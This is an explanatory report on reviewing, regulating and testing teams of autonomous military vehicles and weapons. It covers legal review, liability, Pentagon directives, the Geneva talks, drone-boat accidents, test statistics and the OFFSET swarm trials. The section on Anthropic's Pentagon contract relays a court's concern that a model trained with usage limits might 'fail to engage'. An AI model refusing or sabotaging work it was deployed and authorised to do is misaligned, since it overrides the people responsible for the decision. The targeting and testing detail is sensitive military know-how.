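A rifle is fairly easy to review because the soldier decides whom to shoot. If D picks its own targets within an approved class, its software helps distinguish military targets from civilians, so the reviewer needs to know how often it makes mistakes where the army plans to use it. D might be lawful against ships on an open sea but unlawful against trucks in a market town. In that case, the reviewer can approve it with limits on its targets, area, weather and time in the air. Those limits will have little effect unless they are also included in D's settings and the commander's training.

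### When the weapon is a team

The reviewer also has to decide what counts as the weapon. D's review covers its camera, warhead and targeting software. But A found the men at the bridge, a program on another computer may have labelled them as armed, and the planner picked D. None of these three carries a weapon, and states don't all agree on whether such equipment counts as a "means of warfare". If the reviewers pass each part separately, nobody has reviewed the whole process that leads to an attack.

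The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a better starting point. It is a December 2025 working draft by the group of government experts that conducts the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Under that wording, the planner, A and D could together form one weapon system, even if D can't find a target by itself. Lawyers could still argue about whether vehicles that cooperate for ten minutes are "functionally integrated".

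No reviewer can check every possible team. Suppose a unit has five types of vehicle, and each type is either absent from a team or runs one of two software versions. That gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 different teams, without counting how many vehicles of each type take part. A sixth type raises the number to 728.

The practical alternative is to review limits that hold for every team. For example, only listed aircraft may supply the picture for an attack, and no vehicle may take over an attack with a larger warhead than the commander approved. The reviewer needs evidence that each armed vehicle enforces these limits itself and does nothing when a message is missing.

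Teams also make it harder to determine what counts as one attack. Suppose the planner divides a job among three armed aircraft, each expected to harm one civilian. The commander might find each aircraft's attack acceptable on its own but the total harm to three civilians excessive. Britain and several other states have declared that they judge the military advantage from an attack as a whole rather than from its separate parts. They should therefore also count the harm from the whole attack, and the planner should show the commander that total before he approves the first aircraft's attack.

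### Updates after approval

The reviewer's evidence applies only to the version of the software that testers examined. In the earlier example, D's software mistook one farm truck in 200 for a military one, which gave an 18% chance of at least one mistake among 40 trucks. Suppose an update lets it recognise trucks faster but doubles that error rate. The chance of at least one mistake rises to 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, although D looks the same.

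The update might not be in D at all. A new recognition program in A changes which people appear on the commander's list, and a new entry in a target library may let D attack something that no lawyer has considered. An army that ran a full review of every change would soon fall behind. If a review takes three months and updates arrive every two weeks, about six newer versions exist by the time the lawyers finish. Reviewers therefore need to agree beforehand which changes matter:

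| Change | Possible legal effect | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer map symbols | Probably none, unless they hide a warning | Check and record it |
| Bigger battery in D | D can act for longer after an approval | Recheck the limits on time and area |
| New scores in the planner | It may choose another weapon or skip a second look | Repeat the relevant tests |
| New recognition program in A or D | Different people and objects are mistaken for targets | Repeat the tests and the legal review |
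| New type of target | Nobody has judged whether D can attack it lawfully | New legal review before use |

Small changes can also add up, so the reviewer should compare each version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full review.

Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require people to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also keep a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to build or test the software. The rules don't replace a weapon review, but the record could help a lawyer find out what has changed since the last one.

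### Who answers for an unlawful attack

If the four men had fishing rods and D killed them, it may be hard to convict anyone. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Some courts accept recklessness, but ordinary carelessness is not enough, so a commander who honestly believed the label on his screen would probably not be guilty. Superiors can be held liable for their subordinates' crimes, but D isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

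Manufacturers are also hard to hold liable. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects military suppliers from many lawsuits over faulty designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about but the government did not.

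The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. Human Rights Watch made a related legal argument in 2015 and called for a ban. Their opponents reply that somebody always decides to use the weapon. If the commander knew that D often mistook fishing rods for rifles and sent it anyway, he was at least reckless. They also point out that ordinary weapons malfunction and kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a crime.

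A commander's criminal liability depends on what he knew. In a fleet with vehicles from several makers, he may know very little if the makers haven't told him about faults and changes. His ignorance may clear him of a crime, but it also shows that the army's arrangements for keeping him informed failed. To prevent this, contracts can require makers to report faults to the units that use their vehicles. The fleet can also log which software version produced each label, what the commander saw and what he approved.

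A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the protocol, it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations when the case calls for it. In practice, courts rarely hear victims' claims, and a reasonable mistake may not be a violation at all. In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for certain harm by autonomous weapons without proof of a crime. This would help victims' families and give armies a financial reason to buy reliable software, but states would have to accept a liability they have so far avoided.

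### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, though people often read the quoted phrase as requiring that approval.

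US officials told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defence and small drones, but it lets a unit call almost any arrangement appropriate. For example, launching D for an hour with a list of targets and approving each truck as a target both involve human judgement.

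The procedures set stricter requirements than the phrase does. Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for input. D's expiring approvals would be one way to meet this requirement.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, separate from the legal review. Before development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive this process, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

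Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including those that only engage targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised systems that defend deployed unmanned vehicles against objects. D needs no senior approval if it can attack only targets that the commander picks. If it also has a mode in which it picks its own targets, it generally needs approval, even if the unit promises never to use that mode.

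The directive also requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures fundamentally alter the level of risk. This rule is hard to apply to a team-wide planner, because a change to the planner's scores can raise the risk from D without any change to D. The 2012 text also usefully prohibits an unmanned vehicle whose weapon depends on an operator to select targets from selecting new ones itself when communications fail.

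### A revised doctrine and an overdue directive

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report in NDTV says a new chapter on the future contrasts the current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

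The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. When asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This can be accurate even if the chapter is too, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future, but neither statement commits the Pentagon to keeping a human in the loop.

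On 5 June President Trump ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons to account for recent progress in AI. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a memorandum directing the military to speed up its use of AI while adopting systems that "respect the chain of command". Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had a 90-day deadline, which would have fallen on 3 September. By late November there was no public sign of a new directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the directive without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine. For now, a reviewer outside the Pentagon has to work from the 2023 version.

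The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put some of these rules into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which, as the article notes, has never had a clear definition. It then lists what a weapon must have:

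- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to follow what it is doing
- a way to intervene or end its action, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- compliance with international law and the rules of engagement

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, set up a register of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The register could be especially useful for fleets with systems from several makers, since units that use the same software may learn from each other's near misses.

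Some of the other requirements are hard to meet. Nobody can take manual control of D when its link is down, so the fail-safe would have to make it stop or return to base. A neural network can record the image it received and the label it gave, but not a chain of reasons that a lawyer could follow. The Pentagon has also requested a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would check whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

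The committee urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. In October the defence bill was still not law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. By then Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered plans for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare by October 2027, and the Army had ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires", or weapons, by fiscal year 2028. Reviewers may therefore have to judge more systems before Congress settles the rules.

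### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A supplier can also use a contract to restrict how a weapon's software is used, beyond what the law and the directive require. The AI company Anthropic tried to keep two such limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that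 other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military operations, and that a restricted model might fail when soldiers need it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about current plans than about who may rule out a use in advance.

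On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and an order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and defence contract work.

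The rulings also differ on whether Anthropic had the technical means to enforce its limits. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court's majority thought Anthropic could enforce contractual limits through training, so that a defence system might "fail to engage". The two views can partly be reconciled, because a maker with no access to a delivered model can still shape the next version before delivery. A buyer can reduce the risk that a new version will fail to engage by testing each version for refusals as well as errors.

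Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly restricts its own product. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to help control a weapon.

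### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. A United Nations transcript records that the group agreed on a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could go into either a binding treaty or a political declaration. Drafts from 2024 and 2025 covered human judgement and control, as well as limits on targets, area and time of operation like those a reviewer would attach to D.

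The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the elements shortly before the experts adopted them. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) found that the draft captured much of the discussion and reflected areas of agreement. But the ICRC also wants binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Its main concern, stated in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know this can't properly judge distinction or proportionality. Limiting a class approval to one road for ten minutes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

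The convention's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, which relays Reuters. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has added that precise autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

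Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of the total. The Red Cross cites 163 states that backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than accepting a treaty text does, but even the smaller numbers show broad support.

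The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Over the next two years, the experts will draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The criticism is fair, because the opponents kept their power to block a treaty in 2028. Still, they have agreed to work on the text of an instrument rather than just discuss whether to have one.

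Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could then finish it without American or Russian consent, but it would bind only the states that joined.

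## Testing the whole team before it is fielded

A lawyer who reviews D needs to know how often it makes mistakes, and a platoon leader needs to know the same about the whole team. Tests of single vehicles can't provide this information. In an earlier example, a hill blocked the radio between two supply aircraft, and both flew to the same squad. Each had applied the bidding rule correctly, so each would have passed an individual test.

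Faults can also arise where one maker's equipment connects to another's. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes an Army initiative that asked defence companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate. Such a connection is part of neither product, so neither company's own tests are likely to have covered it.

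### Two accidents with drone boats

The US Navy had two accidents in tests off California in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of a harbour when the unmanned boat's engine came on. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the unmanned boat had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy didn't respond when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* attributes the command to a person, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

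In July an unmanned boat stalled during another test. As officials tried to fix a software fault, a second unmanned boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, identifies the makers as the rivals Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

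The Pentagon then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, according to two other people. L3Harris defended its product, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. In April the Navy had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's boats. A boat that does well in a demonstration can still respond badly to a stalled boat from another maker, or to an engine command while under tow.

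### Two million patterns of radio failure

If the platoon's fleet grew to six vehicles with one operator, there could be a radio link between each pair of the seven, or 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 links. If each link is either up or down, there are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 patterns. Testing each one for ten minutes would take about 40 years of testing continuously. The platoon's original three aircraft and one operator have six links and 64 patterns, which would take less than 11 hours to test.

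Even 2.1 million is an underestimate, because the timing of a link failure also matters. The two supply aircraft would have divided the work properly if the hill had blocked their radio just after they exchanged bids instead of just before.

Testers therefore have to choose which patterns to run, and they could start with the 232 (1 + 21 + 210) in which at most two links are down. A smaller set of only eight patterns can cover every pair of the 21 links in all four combinations of up and down. But about half the links are down in a typical pattern from this set, so the team may return home before a subtler fault can appear.

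Terrain also affects real radio failures. A ridge blocks all the links that cross it at the same time, so testers can use a map to find likely failure patterns. They can then rank cases by likelihood and by how much harm a mistake would do. Losing a link just after a commander approves an attack should rank near the top even if it is rare, and so should a relay swap while soldiers are in the open. Some runs should still use random failure patterns, because the ranking includes only dangers that somebody thought of.

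### From simulation to field runs

Simulation is the fastest way to work through such a list, since a computer can run thousands of missions overnight. The results are only as accurate as the simulated radios, weather and people. The Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) accepts that nobody can test every combat situation live, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for continuous checks of simulations against physical tests. In fiscal 2025, the office rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy because they lacked the resources for such checks. Testers can check a simulator by recording its prediction before a field run. If it predicts that the team will repair its plan in 20 seconds and the repair takes 60 in the field, they have a reason to doubt its other results.

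The next stage mixes real vehicles with simulated ones, as DARPA did when it flew six real aircraft alongside 24 simulated ones. The real vehicles have real batteries and radios, and the simulated ones make the team larger. Testers have to make sure that the simulated vehicles' messages also load the radio network, or the test will only cover the traffic from six radios instead of thirty.

Soldiers can take part in testing before the vehicles are ready. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers spent two weeks running a simulated formation against a human-controlled enemy force. The formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared set of smaller launched drones. The soldiers coordinated well, and their self-rated workload stayed stable as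 the missions became more complex. This is encouraging, but 13 people shared the work, so the study is weak evidence of how one operator would manage six vehicles.

Field runs with soldiers come last because they cost the most. They add mud, fatigue, bad radio reception and misunderstandings, all hard to simulate.

### What 300 clean runs prove

A small number of field runs can prove only so much. Suppose the team fails in a fraction *p* of its missions. The chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would take unusual luck, so testers rule out that value of *p*. The highest failure rate they can't rule out comes from

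> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. After 300, it is just under 1%. Even 1% may be too high, because a unit that flies ten missions a day flies 300 in a month and should expect three failures at that rate.

A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Testers would then need 473 runs in total, with no further failure, to bring it back under 1%. Good teams will also often miss the standard, since a team with a true failure rate of one in 200 missions has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

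The runs also have to be independent. Suppose testers do 30 runs a day for ten days, and whether the team fails depends almost entirely on the day's weather. They then have something closer to ten independent runs than 300, and the bound is about 26%.

Finally, the bound holds only for the conditions of the test. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Army plans to try out supply robots at Camp Ripley in Minnesota. Three hundred clean runs in the snow there would support a bound of "under 1%" for snow, but not for a jungle. DOT&E commonly finds that test plans include too little testing in arctic and tropical environments.

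A count of test failures means little without the total number of tests. After Reuters documented failures in tests of drones made by Anduril, the company called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. It added that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those flights, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed.

### After an update or a new enemy tactic

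After a software update, testers may have to start counting runs again. If the new version completes 30 clean runs, those runs alone support a bound of about 10%, not 1%. Testers can still count the 300 earlier runs if they can show that the change doesn't affect the result, for instance if it only alters the colour of a map symbol. This is much harder to show for a change to the planner, which directs every vehicle. If updates arrive every two weeks, repeating all 300 runs each time would take more than 21 runs a day.

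An enemy weakens the claim in a different way, because he looks for the conditions in which the team fails. Suppose it fails in 1% of ordinary missions, but in half of those where he jams the radio during a relay swap. If he manages this in one mission out of ten, the overall failure rate is

> 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

Once he knows that the tactic works, he will use it more often. Any number of extra runs without jamming would miss this.

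About 3,500 US soldiers reportedly fared poorly in an exercise in Germany in April and May 2026 against an unfamiliar force that included experienced Ukrainian drone operators (Homeland Security News Wire, *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*). Testers can similarly bring in a skilled opposing team and let it change tactics between runs. They should report those runs separately, because the 3/*n* rule assumes constant conditions.

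### What to measure

Mission success alone can hide a lot. A platoon may cross safely because no enemy came down the road during the five minutes when nobody was watching it. Testers need at least six measures:

| Measure | How to record it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mission success | Whether the team met every part of the order, including its bans | A lucky run can hide serious faults |
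| Time to repair a plan | From the first failure until every vehicle has a workable task again | An average hides the few very slow repairs |
| Missed and duplicated tasks | Compare the vehicles' logs with the order | One missed and one duplicated delivery leave the total unchanged |
| Operator workload | Response times, body sensors and a rating after each run | People may rate their own workload too low |
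| Quality of approvals | Plant wrong requests and count how many the commander rejects | A commander who expects traps may reject good requests too |
| Time to abort | From the commander's decision until the vehicle stops or locks its weapon | A test with a perfect link gives only the best case |

DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. Testers should also use sensors or response times where they are available, because Adams and colleagues found a gap between ratings and sensor estimates.

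The 3/*n* rule applies to people as well. If a commander rejects all 20 wrong requests that testers plant, he might still approve up to 14% of such requests in future. He would have to reject 59 out of 59 to show that he approves fewer than 5%, and most exercises couldn't fit in that many.

### Formal verification

Test runs only sample the possible cases, while formal verification tries to cover all of them with a proof. In one common method, model checking, software explores every state that a mathematical model of the team can reach. It either confirms that a rule holds in all of them or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. The number of states limits this method. Six vehicles with ten modes each and 21 links already have about two trillion possible states.

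A good design can make the proof much shorter. For example, D and E must never both hold an approval for the same target. If each vehicle's clock is within two seconds of the true time, an approval that expires at 12:00:00 on D's clock ends by 12:00:02, and one that starts at 12:00:04 on E's clock begins no earlier than 12:00:02, so the two can't overlap. This holds whether or not any message gets through, so the proof covers all 2.1 million link patterns. But if jamming lets D's clock drift by ten seconds, the approvals could overlap.

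In the earlier plan, B replaces C as the relay if C is lost, and A does so only if B is lost too. When A receives nothing from B, it can't tell whether B has crashed or only the radio link between them has failed. No group, whatever its software, can therefore guarantee both that an aircraft always replaces C and that two never leave their posts to do it.

Formal verification also needs an exact rule to check. Engineers can prove that D's weapon stays locked without a valid approval, but they can't prove that D recognises trucks correctly, because nobody has an exact rule for what a truck looks like.

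### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a small program that checks a rule during the mission and steps in before the vehicle breaks it. Engineers use monitors for software that is too complicated to verify, since they can verify the monitor instead. Suppose an aircraft flies towards the school at 15 metres a second. The monitor needs one second to react, the aircraft needs 40 metres to turn, and its measured position may be 10 metres off. The monitor then has to step in at least 65 metres from the boundary. If the position error is larger than 10 metres, the aircraft may still cross the boundary.

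A monitor on one vehicle can guarantee only things that the vehicle can sense and control. It can keep B away from the school, but it can't ensure that somebody is watching the road when B has lost contact with the others. Engineers can sometimes get around this by splitting a group rule into separate rules for each vehicle. If every aircraft has its own block of airspace and a monitor that keeps it there, no two can collide, even if all their radios fail.

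Monitors can also cause problems in combination. If a jammer cuts every link and each monitor responds by sending its aircraft home, the platoon loses its view of the bridge and the road at the same time. Each monitor has worked as designed, so testers would find this problem only by running the whole team.

### The Hawaii tests

From 4 to 13 November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tested unmanned ground vehicles and control systems from six companies. The Army wanted to see how well the equipment could carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Moving one wounded soldier can take four others, and the work is exhausting over long distances in Pacific heat.

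Officials told MeriTalk that the tests exposed several limits. Some vehicles couldn't move well enough over the terrain, and some were too top-heavy to stay stable. Batteries are hard to ship across the Pacific and lose performance in Arctic cold. Some soldiers preferred engines that run on standard military fuel until batteries improve, but engine noise also causes problems.

All these limits concern single vehicles. MeriTalk gives no figures for how often missions failed or how well several vehicles worked together. One official said that a system which struggles in Hawaii's jungle might still be useful in Europe. That is reasonable, but the system would need to be tested there.

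The companies have about 45 days to improve their systems, using comments from soldiers and the Army's test command. After that, the Army plans to hold an operational assessment, in which the systems take part in missions designed with the unit. This order is right because the assessment will examine the revised systems. The assessment is also the first stage that could test a team properly, if the Army records more than whether soldiers liked the equipment. Soldiers have the largest say in which companies advance, and up to six companies may receive prototype agreements worth as much as $2 million each.

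### A smaller test office

Test offices have published few findings on unmanned teams. In January 2025 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, described the Army's programme for small drones launched from other aircraft. The maker had led a flight test in which a helicopter launched a drone and the drone's operators could give it new tasks in flight. But there had been too little operational testing to judge, even preliminarily, whether the drones would be effective.

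In its annual report, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations of military systems of all kinds, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included early fielding without an operational test, and tests of versions that differed from the ones soldiers received. DOT&E had enough data to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems, and found only four fully effective.

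Fewer people now do this work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the cuts that Hegseth ordered in May 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the part of the test office that covers land warfare went from 19 civilian positions to four within a month, and had five in January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes. Staff told GAO that the cuts make it more likely that soldiers will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but GAO did not report a confirmed case.

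Outsiders also find it harder to follow the results. On 30 July 2026 the test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO. The Pentagon called this a security measure, although the reports were still available in August to anyone who knew their web addresses.

### Field early or test first

Hegseth argues for speed, saying the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Soldiers waiting years for a supply robot have to carry the supplies themselves, perhaps under fire. GAO's earlier report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), puts the expected time for major programmes to deliver a first capability at about 12 years on average. A small drone would be out of date by then.

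Hepburn argues in *Bridging the Modernization Gap*, an article from the Army office behind the Hawaii tests, that soldiers' daily use of equipment uncovers integration problems that no laboratory could reproduce. The organisers of the tests leave promising equipment with units after a two-week demonstration. Military Times reports that two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, also want brigades to train with large numbers of autonomous systems before the technology is perfected.

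This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. In 50 runs, soldiers are almost certain to see a fault that occurs in one run in ten, but they have only about a 40% chance of seeing one that occurs in one run in 100. The rarer fault may be the one that sends two armed aircraft to the same target. Starting early also doesn't guarantee that the work will finish early. GAO found that nine programmes which entered the fast-track route with several immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them.

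GAO argued in a 2025 report that programmes usually run late because they began with unrealistic plans, and that testing only reveals the problems. It wants testers involved from the start, with short rounds of testing and regular feedback from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations. GAO's approach would make testing faster and more useful, but finding a rare fault would still take hundreds of runs.

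How much testing a small unit does before using a system should depend on what a failure would do. A supply robot that gets stuck in a ditch causes a delay, so soldiers can reasonably start using it early, with a person nearby who can stop it. They should still treat it as heavy machinery, since an unmanned system can cause an accident without firing a weapon, as happened when the boat capsized its tug. Functions that select targets or release weapons need fuller testing before use and after every change that affects them.

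A unit can also use early fielding to gather evidence. It could receive the whole team with the weapons locked and use it for observation, relay and resupply while the software logs every lost link, repaired plan and duplicated task. Ten missions a day would give 300 runs in a month. These runs could be used together to estimate a failure rate only if the software stayed the same, and they would provide no evidence about the weapons.

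## Comparing the claims with field trials and combat use

A soldier who hears about a new swarm usually sees a short video or a press release, not a test log. Six questions help him work out what happened:

1. How many vehicles moved at the same time, and how many of them were simulated?
2. How many people supported them, including those who changed the batteries?
3. Did the vehicles change their behaviour because of one another, or did they only fly together?
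4. Did anyone attack the radio links or the GPS signal?
5. Who chose the targets, and what could that person see?
6. Who reported the result, and what do they gain from a good one?

A light show with thousands of drones does very well on the first question but fails the third, because each drone follows a precomputed path.

### OFFSET's vehicle counts

DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, is unusually well documented. It aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 air and ground vehicles in a city. DARPA held six field experiments, starting with an indoor rehearsal at a New York fire-service site in March 2018 and ending at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two contractors, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a swarm.

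The best-known numbers come from the final field experiment of DARPA's OFFSET program. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones, and that one Northrop operator controlled 174 vehicles. The figure of more than 300 vehicles in DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) is the total for both companies' fleets.

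The Raytheon team had wanted at least 250 real vehicles. It ended up with 183, including 139 aircraft, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). Brown and Adams both worked on the team's system, and Adams also led the workload study discussed earlier. On 16 November, 91 vehicles were ready and 74 took part, many of them more than once. The 74 were counted over a whole shift, so the number moving at any one moment was probably lower.

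C4ISRNET doesn't report on which day the 130 drones took part, or whether they all moved at once. The number is plausible, because the team had 140 real vehicles in the launch area for its last shift. But two commanders shared the work in that shift, so if the 130 drones were used then, the operator wasn't controlling them alone.

The 30 simulated drones give the operator more to follow on the display, but they don't make the launch harder because, as Brown and Adams explain, simulated and real aircraft don't block each other. Blockages did occur among the real aircraft. Their GPS positions could be off by five metres, so the team wanted five metres between vehicles on the ground, but 240 vehicles would not fit in the launch zone at that spacing. Simulations with the aircraft only two metres apart produced fewer blockages, but these lasted much longer because the aircraft couldn't get out.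 Launching in two waves instead of one helped.

On 16 November the logs recorded 241 blockages of up to a minute, and very few longer ones. The commander had to nudge or stop some vehicles by hand to clear the traffic. The team's simulator had predicted this fairly well, with an average of 38 blockages at the start of the mission compared with 31 in the field. It also predicted a traffic jam at one heavily defended building, but none formed in the exercise because the mock defences disabled the aircraft near it.

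Northrop's number is the stronger of the two. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, by the company's own engineers, describes 174 real vehicles in use at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, out of 274 the team had brought.

### The people around OFFSET's one operator

One person entered Northrop's commands, but that person was part of the team described earlier, which had its own commander, engineer and field staff. Eight or nine people worked in field support, and another company sent a network engineer. The total was 13 or 14 people, or about 13 vehicles for each person. This is still far fewer people than a crew of two or three for every drone, although the vehicles carried no real weapons and operated on a training site.

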